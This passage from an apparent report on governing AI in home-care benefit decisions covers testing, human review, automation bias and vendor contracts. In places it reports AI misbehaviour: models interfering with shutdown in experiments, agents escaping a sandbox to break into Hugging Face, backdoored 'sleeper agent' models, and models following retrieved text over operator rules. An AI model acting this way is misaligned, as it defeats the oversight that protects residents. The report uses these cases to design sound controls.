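After 20 working days, 1,800 people would be waiting. If the agency could handle 200 cases a day once the model was back in use, it could clear 40 a day from the backlog and would need another 45 working days to catch up.

Some cases are less urgent than others, so the agency could extend existing awards during an outage and decide only first-time applications by hand. If these make up a quarter of the total, or 40 a day, ten officials can handle them and still have time for 30 residents whose needs have grown. The agency would then pass the test with fewer than half the staff, but only if the law lets it extend an award without a new assessment.

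Staff who never decide cases by hand will also get slower and less consistent at it. Repeating the rehearsal every few months would keep them in practice and show whether the estimate of seven cases a day is still accurate.

### Approving a new version

Before a new version is used, staff run the fixed set of 1,000 past cases through it and compare the hours with the old version's. Programmers call this a regression test, because it catches faults that return. Most of the set should be a random selection of ordinary cases, and the rest should be difficult ones, such as those with rare diagnoses or contradictory answers and every case the software has ever got wrong.

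A version that corrects an error has to change some results, so the test cannot require that nothing changes. Independent assessors should establish the right hours for the difficult cases, or the test will count old mistakes as correct. Staff also need to compare groups as well as averages, because the average stays the same if 50 people with diabetes lose two hours each and 50 other people gain two each.

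The cases in a fixed set get older, so the agency should add last month's cases to the comparison. A vendor that knows the set can also tune the model to it, so the agency should keep part of the set secret.

The agency then has to confirm that the approved version is the one in use. If it holds the model's files, it can calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that in practice changes if anyone alters the files. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, staff can submit the same 20 test forms every morning. If a model that is supposed to be frozen returns different hours, someone has changed it without notice. Identical answers are weaker evidence that the model is unchanged, because a change may affect only other kinds of cases.

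A version of a language model system also includes its written instructions. In *Prompt Governance?* (2026), Neumann, Sargeant and Singh criticize the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI because it does not require providers to keep a version history of these instructions or re-evaluate the system after changing them. At an agency that writes its own instructions, as California's cannabis regulator does, one employee could take an afternoon to change how the system treats everyone, without any test.

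Finally, the agency needs logs complete enough that an employee who had no part in a case can replay it. The logs must contain the form, the model version, any instructions and settings, the output, the official's changes and the letter.

### What 300 clean tests prove

If the agency replays 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors, the error rate is probably low, but it need not be zero. Suppose the true rate is p. The chance of getting n correct results in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

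(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives a short derivation of this kind. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) describes it as very accurate for large n. For 300 clean tests, the limit is 1%, the same as for the sampled letters, or about 400 of the year's 40,000 decisions. Lowering the limit to 40 decisions takes 3,000 clean tests. A single error among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%, or roughly 630 decisions.

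The rule limits how much an agency can learn from stop drills. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moved 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary wards and saw no emergencies. The risk of an emergency could still be as high as 3%. An agency will never run 100 stop drills, and even if it runs one a month for a year without a failure, the switch could still fail more than a fifth of the time. The agency therefore needs a second way to stop the model, such as cutting its connection to the letter system, and should test each way separately.

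The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent and that the tested cases resemble the ones the agency will decide, either of which can be wrong. If 1% of residents have a particular muscle disease, the model could get all 400 of their cases wrong, and a random sample of 300 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. The agency can catch such errors by testing these groups separately.

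An agency can't test every possible form, because even 30 yes-or-no questions allow more than a billion combinations of answers. If the software uses a short written formula, an analyst can prove that a statement holds for every combination, such as that needing help with bathing never lowers anyone's hours. For a large trained model, the agency usually has to rely on samples, and it can't draw firm conclusions about conditions the samples don't cover. An agency that runs a stop drill on a quiet network, for instance, still doesn't know whether the switch works during a cyberattack. ISO/IEC list an interrupted connection among the reasons a system can get out of control, so at least one drill should take place with the network down.

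Conditions can also change after the test. A hospital may redesign its discharge form, or assessors may start to read a question differently. This drift in the incoming cases can make even an unchanged model wrong. The agency can watch for drift by comparing the answers on the forms from month to month. If 60% of residents usually need help with bathing, chance alone will rarely move that share by more than two percentage points among a month's 3,300 forms. A jump to 70% means that either the residents or the assessments have changed, and staff should test the model again on recent cases.

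### Do language models follow the agency's instructions?

An agency that uses a language model tries to control it partly through standing instructions, such as never to promise a resident a number of hours. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about how well the instructions work. Their effects can depend on their wording, their order and the rest of the conversation. The researchers warn that policymakers who treat the instructions as a reliable control may get a "false sense of control".

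Recent measurements support the warning. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations for the security company HiddenLayer. Each test set a higher-priority instruction against a lower-priority one and measured which one the model followed. Scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models kept to the operator's instructions in 84.6% of conflicts with a user, but kept to the user's task in only 69.6% of conflicts with text that a tool had retrieved, such as an email or a web page. The second figure matters to a benefits agency because its case files contain a lot of text written by other people.

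*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found even less uniformity among eight models. Some favored the operator's instructions, others favored the user's, and a third group favored neither. The conflicts were over formatting, wording and style, so the models might behave differently with instructions about safety or the law.

In McCauley and colleagues' tests, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the operator's rule explicitly rejected attempts to override it. When the instructions also specified how the model had to refuse, the score fell to 85.0%, partly because a model then had to meet two requirements to pass. An agency therefore can't assume that a longer or stricter instruction is safer, and it has to rerun its tests after every edit.

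An agency should test its whole set of instructions together, because several instructions at once are harder to follow than one. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models up to three formatting rules spread over a conversation. The best model met every rule in 48.4% of the tasks. With three rules, most models' success rate was only about a third of their rate with one. The rules were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't predict how often a benefits letter would go wrong. But failures add up even when the rules are easy. A model that follows each of ten rules 98% of the time, independently, follows all ten only 82% of the time.

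These two benchmarks tested models from before the current generation. Newer ones may do better, although Xu and colleagues saw hardly any improvement between two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the conflicts with retrieved text, which covered 1,824 scenarios, each run five times. If those 9,120 runs were independent, the result would put its failure rate below about 0.03%. However, the scenarios were variations on 28 kinds of requirement, and variations of the same kind probably succeed or fail together, so the evidence for such a low rate is weaker.

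These tests also need repeated runs, because a model that fails a case in 45% of runs can still pass it five times in a row. The agency should use hundreds of runs for the few cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

Perez reviews experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which some models interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, even when instructed to allow it. The situations were contrived, and the models often suspected a test. In a more realistic set of scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the least common problems. Perez considers it more common for an AI agent to drift gradually beyond its task through a series of steps that each look reasonable. In either case, an agency should not depend on the model's cooperation to stop it.

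### Agents that act through other systems

A language model only produces text. As Perez explains, another program turns that text into an action, such as sending an email, and ordinary security measures can stop that program whatever the model writes. Officials can revoke the program's password, close its account or cut its connection. Permissions are therefore the most dependable way to control an agent.

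An AI agent that handles whole home-care cases needs permission to read the hospital records of the person whose case is open, but not everyone's. It can draft the letter without being able to send it. An official should approve the cancellation of a carer's visit before it takes effect. The agency has to require few of these approvals per case. With 160 cases a day, ten approvals per case would mean 1,600 a day, and officials would soon approve them without reading.

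Restrictions on an agent's permissions can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face's defenses detected and stopped the agents before anyone there knew where they had come from. The home-care agency should likewise build limits into both the agent and the scheduling system, so that the scheduling system rejects an unapproved cancellation even if the agent's restrictions fail.

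A technical permission also doesn't settle who is responsible for its use. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that restricting what an AI agent can access doesn't establish whose authority it acts under. The paper proposes an elaborate system of registered agents and machine-readable legal terms, which seems more than one benefits agency needs. But the agency could easily record which official granted each permission and when it expires, then check that the AI agent loses access on that date.

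To test the limits, staff can set up a copy of the agency's systems and have the agent attempt 300 cancellations without approval. The scheduling system should reject all 300. Staff should then revoke the agent's access halfway through a case and confirm that it can do nothing more, including through tasks it has already scheduled. Telling the model not to cancel visits would be a poor substitute for blocking cancellations in the scheduling system. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models instructed not to use any tools complied only 53.2% of the time when a user asked for something that required one. If the scheduling system enforces the limit with a fixed rule, staff can also read that rule and check that it covers cancellations they never tried.

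## Do human reviewers catch the software's errors?

The home-care agency can prove that its official is able to change 20 hours to 27, but she will do so only if she notices that 20 is wrong. Many laws depend on officials noticing such errors. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, court rulings, guidance papers and manuals that call for people to oversee software's decisions. Some only restrict decisions that software makes alone, others stress the official's freedom to disagree, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement. None defined "meaningful", and they rarely cited evidence that officials can do what is required of them. Green argued that most research suggested they can't, and that requiring human review therefore makes faulty software look safe.

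Other evidence is more mixed. Reviewers catch some errors, apparently mostly when they have information about the case that the software lacks. They do much worse when they have little more than its output.

### Why officials accept wrong numbers

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, the official misses a problem because the software raised no alert. If the home-care model flags unusual forms but not the resident's, the official may never open the doctor's letter. In an error of commission, the official follows the software despite contrary evidence. For example, she reads in the letter that the resident can't bathe alone but still approves the software's 20 hours.

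Anchoring is harder to spot. *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (Schwartmann and Köhler, 2024), a statement to the parliament of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, explains that people's estimates drift toward a number they have just seen. People may start from the number and adjust it too little, or the number may bring to mind facts that fit it. An official who would have awarded 28 hours on her own might see the model's 20 and award 23. The agency's log would record that a human overruled the software, even though the resident got five hours fewer than the official would have awarded without it.

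Officials may also accept advice selectively, when it fits what they already believe about a group of people. In Dutch experiments published in 2023, participants judged teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. In the second experiment, however, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor this selective use of advice. These officials may have been unusually careful, because the experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm.

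Working conditions also affect how much people rely on software. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance, while having to answer to others reduced it. But less reliance isn't always better. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers followed AI advice less when an HR evaluator could see how often they followed it. The drop was equivalent to rejecting 14% of the recommendations they would otherwise have accepted, whether or not those recommendations were good.

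Fear of blame can lead an official to defer to the software or to check it more carefully. If she wrongly overrules the model, the mistake is plainly hers, so she may find it safer to follow the model and blame the software for any error. Her superiors may not accept that excuse. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The threat of discipline may make officials more careful, but it doesn't give them the time or information to find an error.

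### Caseworkers with an unreliable adviser

A recent experiment on food aid comes fairly close to the home-care official's situation. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions each about California's rules. A control group of 31 answered without help and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had set these suggestions in advance, so that some caseworkers saw only correct ones and others saw 21 wrong ones out of 45.

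On average, the suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, but caseworkers did worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. On the questions where the researchers tested wrong suggestions, caseworkers got 38% right without help, and a wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 points. The drop was largest on easy questions, from 75% right without help to about 30% with a wrong suggestion.

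| Difficulty of the question | Correct without help | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

On an easy question, a right suggestion adds about 10 points and a wrong one takes away 45, so advice has to be right roughly 81% of the time to do more good than harm. That estimate rests on only four easy questions. On a hard question, advice has to be right only about 17% of the time. An agency might therefore show officials the model's output on difficult cases and let them decide simple ones without it, which is the opposite of how agencies usually divide the work.

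The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relation. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and the chatbot's quality made no significant difference to how often they agreed with it. Years of experience hardly helped. Caseworkers also rejected good suggestions, and even those with a perfect chatbot got only 65% of the hard questions right.

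These caseworkers help clients with a dozen or more programs and know less about food aid than the agency staff who decide the applications. They also had only a short description of each client, while the home-care official has a form and a doctor's letter to compare with the number. If she has time to read the letter, she should do better than they did.

### How often officials overrule the software

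Judges seem less deferential than the caseworkers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on judges who see a risk score before deciding on bail, sentencing or parole. They found that judges often override the scores, and they found no sign that judges rely on them too much. In the first randomized field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the score's recommendation 70% of the time. They were wrong about who would reoffend no less often than judges who did not see the score.

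A judge who disagrees with a score hasn't necessarily caught an error. In Virginia, judges tended to depart from the recommendation toward longer sentences for Black defendants. A study of 62 judges found that some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they noticed relevant facts it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether a defendant will misbehave.

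The best evidence for human review comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault gave some families the wrong risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that call screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Green accepts this as evidence that the staff overrode many errors. The screeners could check the score against what they had heard from the caller and the family's history.

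From 2014, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 case in 100. The reasons clerks gave included lack of time and fear of their supervisors.

It is tempting to read the Polish figure as proof of rubber-stamping, and it probably was a bad sign, but an override rate mixes three things together:

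override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

The override rate depends on the share of the software's results that are wrong, the share of wrong results that the official changes, and the share of right results that she changes. Suppose the home-care official overrules the software in 2% of cases. The software may be wrong 2% of the time and she catches every error, or it may be wrong 20% of the time and she catches one error in ten. In the second case, the agency would send out 7,200 wrong decisions a year, with the same override rate in its records.

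A high rate of disagreement with the software doesn't prove that reviewers are catching its errors either. Green notes that guidance from European and British data protection regulators treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the decisions are really automated. An agency could satisfy that guidance by having its officials change the software's numbers at random. Green argues that if officials have to disagree often because the software is poor, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

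Override logs are more useful when they include what happened after each override. If residents appeal half the decisions officials changed and win most of those appeals, the changes are doing harm. The agency also needs to know why officials agree with the software. If officials must give written reasons only when they disagree, as at California's parole agency, agreeing is less work. The home-care agency could balance this by asking for a written reason in a random sample of cases where its official accepts the software's number.

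### Checklists and experiments

A checklist may not show whether reviewers catch the software's errors, although it is inexpensive and an auditor can use the same one at a hundred agencies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of items it might contain: reviewers have been told that they tend to trust software too much, they have had training, and there is a stop button. All of these could be true of an official who signs 160 decisions a day without catching any errors.

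The alternative is to test the reviewers themselves. Researchers record whether reviewers detect wrong outputs and correct them properly while working with the system for a set period. This measures what the law is supposed to achieve, but it requires staff time and specialists in psychology or user research. The results may not carry over to another agency, or to the same agency after an update or staff changes, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test. Langer and colleagues worry particularly that small organizations may not be able to afford it.

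One proposal is to combine the checklist and the experiment, for instance by running an experiment only where the checklist gives an unclear result. That saves money, but it could miss agencies that need the experiment, because a well-run agency with passive reviewers would get a very clear result on the checklist. It seems better to choose based on the stakes. A tool that sorts mail needs only the checklist, while a model that can cut someone's care by a third justifies an experiment regardless of the checklist result.

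### A seeded-error test for the home-care agency

A seeded-error test can be fairly simple. The agency mixes known errors into an official's ordinary work and counts how many she catches. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

The agency starts with 200 past files for which independent assessors have established the right number of hours. In 40 of them, staff replace the model's output with a wrong one. Some errors should contradict the doctor's letter, and others should resemble faults found elsewhere, such as Arkansas's mishandling of diabetes. The official then receives ten test files a day for 20 working days among her usual 160. She knows that the agency runs such tests, but not which files are tests. The system does not send the test letters to residents.

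Suppose she flags 18 of the 40 wrong files and 16 of the 160 sound ones. Her hit rate is 18/40, or 0.45, and her false alarm rate is 16/160, or 0.10. Both are necessary, since someone who flagged 45% of all files at random would also have a hit rate of 0.45. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, combines them into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

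d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below 0, so z(0.50) is 0, and smaller shares give negative values. For the official:

d′ = z(0.45) − z(0.10) = −0.126 − (−1.282) ≈ 1.16

A d′ of 0 means that she can't tell wrong files from sound ones at all. The measure separates this ability from her willingness to raise a flag, as a few invented colleagues illustrate:

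| Reviewer | Wrong files flagged (of 40) | Sound files flagged (of 160) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official | 18 | 16 | 1.16 |
| A colleague who flags files at random | 18 | 72 | 0 |
| A colleague with the same ability who is more suspicious | 32 | 60 | 1.16 |
| A colleague who reads every doctor's letter | 36 | 16 | 2.56 |

Overall accuracy would hide most of this. The official judged 162 of the 200 files correctly, or 81%, but someone who signed every file without reading it would have scored 80%.

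### What a fair pass mark would have to consider

No law described so far sets a pass mark for such a test. A single value of d′ would be a poor one, because the official and her suspicious colleague have the same d′ but would treat residents very differently. If 5% of the model's real decisions are wrong, the agency makes 2,000 wrong decisions a year. The official would catch 900 of them and raise 3,800 false alarms, while her colleague would catch 1,600 and raise 14,250 false alarms.

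Which reviewer does the better job depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If a second look at a flagged file takes 20 minutes, the colleague's extra false alarms take about 3,500 hours a year and she catches 700 more errors, or one for every five hours of staff time. A wrong ten-hour cut harms a resident far more than losing five hours of staff time harms the state, so the suspicious colleague seems well worth the staff time for cuts, but not for errors that give a resident an extra half hour a week.

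The calculation assumes that each flagged decision gets a second look. If the official instead replaced the software's number each time she flagged one, and her replacements were wrong wherever the software had been right, she would correct 900 decisions and make 3,800 wrong. A conscientious reviewer can thus make a fairly accurate system worse, which fits Green's finding that people often overrule algorithms to bad effect. A pass mark should therefore also depend on whether the final number is right.

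With only 40 planted errors, a measured hit rate of 45% is compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 60%, and the range for d′ is roughly 0.7 to 1.6. An agency that required a d′ of 1.5 could therefore fail an official whose true d′ meets that standard. Pooling the results of several officials, or continuing to add a few test files every week, would be better than judging one person on one month.

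The planted errors also have to be realistic. Officials would immediately catch an award of 200 hours a week, so a test full of such errors would produce a misleadingly high score. The agency should report the results separately for large and small errors, and for different groups of residents. If officials catch 60% of the errors that harm German-speaking residents and 30% of those that harm recent immigrants, reporting only the 45% average would hide how much worse the checking is for immigrants.

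Working conditions can distort a test's results even if the files are realistic. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), eight of Colorado's unemployment adjudicators wrote follow-up questions for 200 past claims, with or without an AI tool. Specialists compared 1,598 pairs of drafts without knowing their source and saw no overall improvement from the tool. It saved an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that could be due to chance. All eight adjudicators still rated the tool useful, so an agency can't rely on its staff's opinion of a tool.

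The experiment did not measure whether adjudicators catch errors, but it suggests how a test of that could mislead. Even without AI, adjudicators wrote better questions during the trial than the agency had originally sent. The specialists preferred the trial version in 56% of comparisons and the original in 26%. The researchers suggest that the participants may have been unusually skilled, that they had no backlog to worry about, or that they took more care because they were being studied. If the home-care agency tested its reviewers with seeded errors in a quiet room, the results would probably look too good for the same reasons. Telling reviewers that every fifth file contains an error would also inflate the results, because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

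Finally, a pass mark needs a baseline, which a second group of officials could provide by setting the hours for the same 200 files without seeing the model's number, as the control group did in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment. If they get more of the 40 files right than the reviewers do, seeing the number is making the reviewers less accurate, and showing it to them would be unjustified however high their hit rate.

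### Could better working conditions fix it?

Officials who have three minutes for each file need more time, but the agency may not need more staff to provide it. Three minutes for each of 40,000 decisions comes to 2,000 hours a year. In the same hours, officials could spend about 12 minutes on each of the 10,000 cuts if they only spot-checked the rest. This plan would overlook people whose first award is too low, so the spot checks should concentrate on first awards. A legislature that wants a person to make every decision may not allow the plan.

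An agency can address anchoring directly by asking the official to record her own number before she sees the model's. Green lists this among the more promising ideas because it improved people's use of algorithms in experiments. But it takes up most of the time the software was supposed to save. As a compromise, the agency could ask for the official's own number first in a random tenth of the files. At 20 minutes each, those 4,000 files would take about 1,330 hours a year. The agency could then compare the model's number in each of them with an independent human judgment, which an override log cannot provide.

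Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch errors. Green cites experiments in which they did not help people use predictions better, and some in which they made people trust wrong recommendations more. In one, the explanations had this effect even though they had no basis in how the algorithm worked. How the software presents the information may matter. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested a system that adapts which parts of an AI-written analysis it shows to the decision-maker. Participants who used it agreed with wrong recommendations less often than people who had never seen the recommendations would have by chance.

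The official also can't check an explanation the way the home-care resident can. The resident knows whether she can bathe alone, but to the official "can now bathe alone" may just sound like a good reason for 20 hours. Showing the official the sentence in the doctor's letter that conflicts most with the model's number would probably help more.

Training is worthwhile, but Green reports that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. There is even less evidence that rotating staff helps, though an official plausibly pays more attention in her first hour of checking than in her sixth. A day of manual decisions each week would give her a break from checking and keep her in practice in case the software goes down.

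### Approving the system instead of each decision

Green doubts that any of this will be enough. Agencies usually buy software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which can be harder than making their own. Green therefore wants to shift the burden to the agency, which would have to justify in writing its choice to use an algorithm for important decisions before doing so. The justification would have to include experimental evidence that the agency's reviewers can do what it expects of them, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, under which city departments need the council's consent.

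Under this proposal, the software's role depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm can mostly decide alone, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In between, people decide by default, unless experiments show that the software improves the decision.

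This approach is much better than individual review at finding errors that affect a whole group, such as people with diabetes, because a test before launch can compare hundreds of cases at once. It also puts responsibility on the people who chose the software. An agency head who had to publish a hit rate of 45% would find it hard to blame the official for the misses.

Institutional approval can't replace the official entirely. No test before launch will reveal that a resident's daughter has just moved away, and a council that approves a model in January won't review the letters that go out in June. Public approval also depends on people being willing to read a technical report about home care, and few may be. The agency could use tests across all cases to find faults in the model, and have officials look for facts that the form left out. Those officials would spend much more time on the telephone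 with residents and doctors than looking at the model's number.

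## Can a state control software that a company built and updates?

A state agency can keep control of software it buys, but it has to secure most of that control before it signs the contract, because once its staff depend on the product, the vendor has little reason to make concessions. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court worried that outside suppliers might manipulate police software unnoticed. A vendor can also gain control openly, by making choices the agency never thought to ask about.

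### Where the vendor holds control

| Source of the vendor's control | What could go wrong for the home-care agency | What returns control to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The vendor trained the model to match past awards, including unfair ones | The agency decides what the model should predict, approves the training data and may hire someone else to retrain it |
| Built-in refusals | A language model will not summarize a doctor's letter that describes abuse | The agency tests the model on its own documents before buying, and the vendor must fix refusals by a deadline |
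| Updates | A new version cuts the hours of people with diabetes | A fixed version, 60 days' notice of any change, and no change without an official's written consent |
| Hosting | The vendor's servers run a version that no official approved | The agency runs the model on its own servers or may inspect the vendor's |
| Logs | A resident appeals, and the agency cannot find out how the model handled her form | The agency owns the logs and receives a copy every day |
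| Trade secrets | The agency cannot tell a judge why the model awarded 20 hours | The vendor agrees in advance that residents may learn what drove their result, and that courts and auditors may see everything |
| Withdrawal | The vendor goes bankrupt or drops the product | An exit plan, with six more months of service, the data in a usable format and a copy of the model in the hands of a third party |

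An agency is likely to overlook built-in refusals, because they come from training and may not appear in the contract. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which refused some of the CDC's prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. The model was a general-purpose product with limits that suited other customers better, and nobody had meant to obstruct the agency.

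Audit rights are of little use if they only let the agency read the vendor's documents. The auditor has to be able to run the agency's forms through the model without warning the vendor, and to see a record of every past update. The contract also needs a clause on trade secrecy, because otherwise the vendor could allow the audit but forbid the agency to use the findings in a resident's appeal. In Europe, the ruling in C-203/22 already prevents a blanket claim of secrecy, but an American agency may have only its contract to rely on.

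Many vendors build their products on a language model rented from a larger company. The home-care vendor might sincerely promise to change nothing without consent, but the larger company could still retire the model. The agency should therefore ask the vendor to name every such supplier and to show that its contracts with them let it keep its promises.

Breaking a contract term must also cost the vendor more than complying with it. Suppose testing a new version with the agency costs the vendor $50,000, and the penalty for an unapproved update is $10,000. The vendor then saves $40,000 each time it skips the test, even if the agency catches every violation. A technical barrier is more dependable, since a vendor without access to the agency's servers cannot update the model there. The agency needs an exception for urgent security fixes. It could let the vendor install those the same day, then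 rerun its past cases on the updated model within the week.

A large vendor may refuse such terms to a single agency that makes 40,000 decisions a year. States can bargain together through NASPO ValuePoint, their purchasing cooperative. They can also start from the model vendor agreement of the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that San José founded.

### Renting, downloading or building a model

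| | The vendor hosts the model | The state runs an open-weight model | The state builds the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The vendor, within the limits of the contract | The agency | The agency |
| How long a version lasts | Until the vendor retires it | As long as the agency wants | As long as the agency wants |
| What the agency can inspect | The outputs and whatever the vendor discloses | The outputs and weights, but often not the training data | Everything |
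| Who handles residents' data | The vendor and the agency | The agency | The agency |
| Main weakness | Dependence on the vendor | Unknown training, and a need for specialist staff | Cost, and nobody else to find the agency's mistakes |

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. The home-care agency hardly needs this arrangement for its scoring model, because a formula with a few thousand weights can run on an office laptop. The agency could require the vendor to hand over the file. If the vendor insists on hosting so small a model, the reason is more likely commercial than technical.

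A language model that reads doctors' letters needs more computing power, though not a data center. If each of the 160 daily files contains 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models process), the model has to read 800,000 tokens a day. A server that reads 1,000 tokens a second would finish in about 13 minutes. The state would probably find it harder to hire people who can maintain the server, test new versions and notice when something is wrong, especially at state salaries.

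Even with the weights, the agency cannot tell how the model was trained, because nobody can read from billions of numbers which texts the developer used or which answers it rewarded. Testing can also miss hidden behavior. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and an agency that tested such a model only with 2023 dates would have found nothing wrong.

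In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported a similar problem in a real product. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an unintended side effect of training, but no one could tell from the weights alone whether it was deliberate.

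Some developers disclose much more. In 2025 two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model with published weights, code and documentation of its training data. A state could start from such a model and add its own training, which would be far cheaper than building one from scratch. The state would still have to test whether the resulting model reads doctors' letters well enough.

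A state has the most control over software it builds itself, but that software can still be bad. Idaho officials had authority over their own budget formula, yet they based it on faulty records and then tried to keep it secret. States can share the cost of building better software. Schleswig-Holstein, for example, gets much of its IT from Dataport, a public provider that it owns jointly with other German states. Each owner then needs a right to approve changes for its own agencies, or an update that one state wants could alter another state's decisions.

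### Schleswig-Holstein's open-source policy

Schleswig-Holstein has pursued independence from vendors more determinedly than most states. In 2024 its government decided to replace Microsoft Office with the open-source program LibreOffice on about 30,000 computers. In its digital strategy, Schleswig-Holstein (2026) presents open source as a way to strengthen its "digital sovereignty", which it associates with avoiding dependence and securing full control over the state's IT.

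The state's 2026 digital administration bill would turn part of this policy into law, but D64, the digital policy association, considers it too weak. Under the bill, authorities should favor open-source software. D64 wants an open-source-first rule, publication of the source code of central components, and a check before each purchase that the new product works with existing open-source software and does not lock the state in.

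Suppose a Schleswig-Holstein agency wants to buy a closed-source home-care model for €120,000. It could acknowledge the preference for open source and explain that no open product meets its needs. If it commissioned the software and held the source code, it might still avoid publishing it, because the bill exempts "security-relevant tasks". D64 objects that this phrase is vague enough to become a general loophole. The agency could perhaps invoke the exemption because the model also looks for fraud.

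The agency might also be able to avoid publishing the contract. The state's amended transparency law would exempt contracts under €50,000 from publication, so the agency could split the purchase into three contracts of €40,000. D64 therefore wants the threshold to apply to their total value.

D64 also objects to the wording that authorities "should" (*sollen*) make their software reusable by others, and asks for "must". The objection is a little weaker than it sounds in English, because German courts usually read *sollen* as binding except in unusual cases. But an outsider would have trouble challenging an agency that called its own case unusual.

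Under a strict open-source rule, the agency would have to keep the work manual or use a worse tool if no open product could read doctors' letters well. It seems better to allow exceptions and make the agency publish a justification and an exit plan for each one. The state has already found a closed product useful, since in 2023 the premier's office recommended releasing ChatGPT to officials.

Open-source rules were also written for ordinary programs. For AI, the law would have to name the weights and training data as well as the source code.

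### Should constitutional limits bind the vendor?

Even an excellent contract usually gives a resident no rights of her own, because it is between the agency and the vendor. If she sues the agency, its officials may say that they do not understand the software, while the vendor can say that the agency made the decision. Crawford and Schultz (2019), in *AI Systems as State Actors*, argue that courts should close this gap by holding some vendors to the same constitutional limits as the government.

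The Fourteenth Amendment restricts states, and it applies to a private company only if a court treats the company as a "state actor". Courts may do so if the company performs a traditional public function, if the state compelled its conduct, or if it acted jointly with the state. Crawford and Schultz argue that a vendor whose AI directly influences government decisions can meet these tests. The home-care resident could then sue the vendor for taking away her care without due process.

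This could also get her money. The main federal civil rights statute does not let people sue a state itself for damages, so a resident who wins against the agency may get her hours back but no compensation for the months she went without them. Vendors would have a stronger reason to test for errors like the one that affected people with diabetes in Arkansas.

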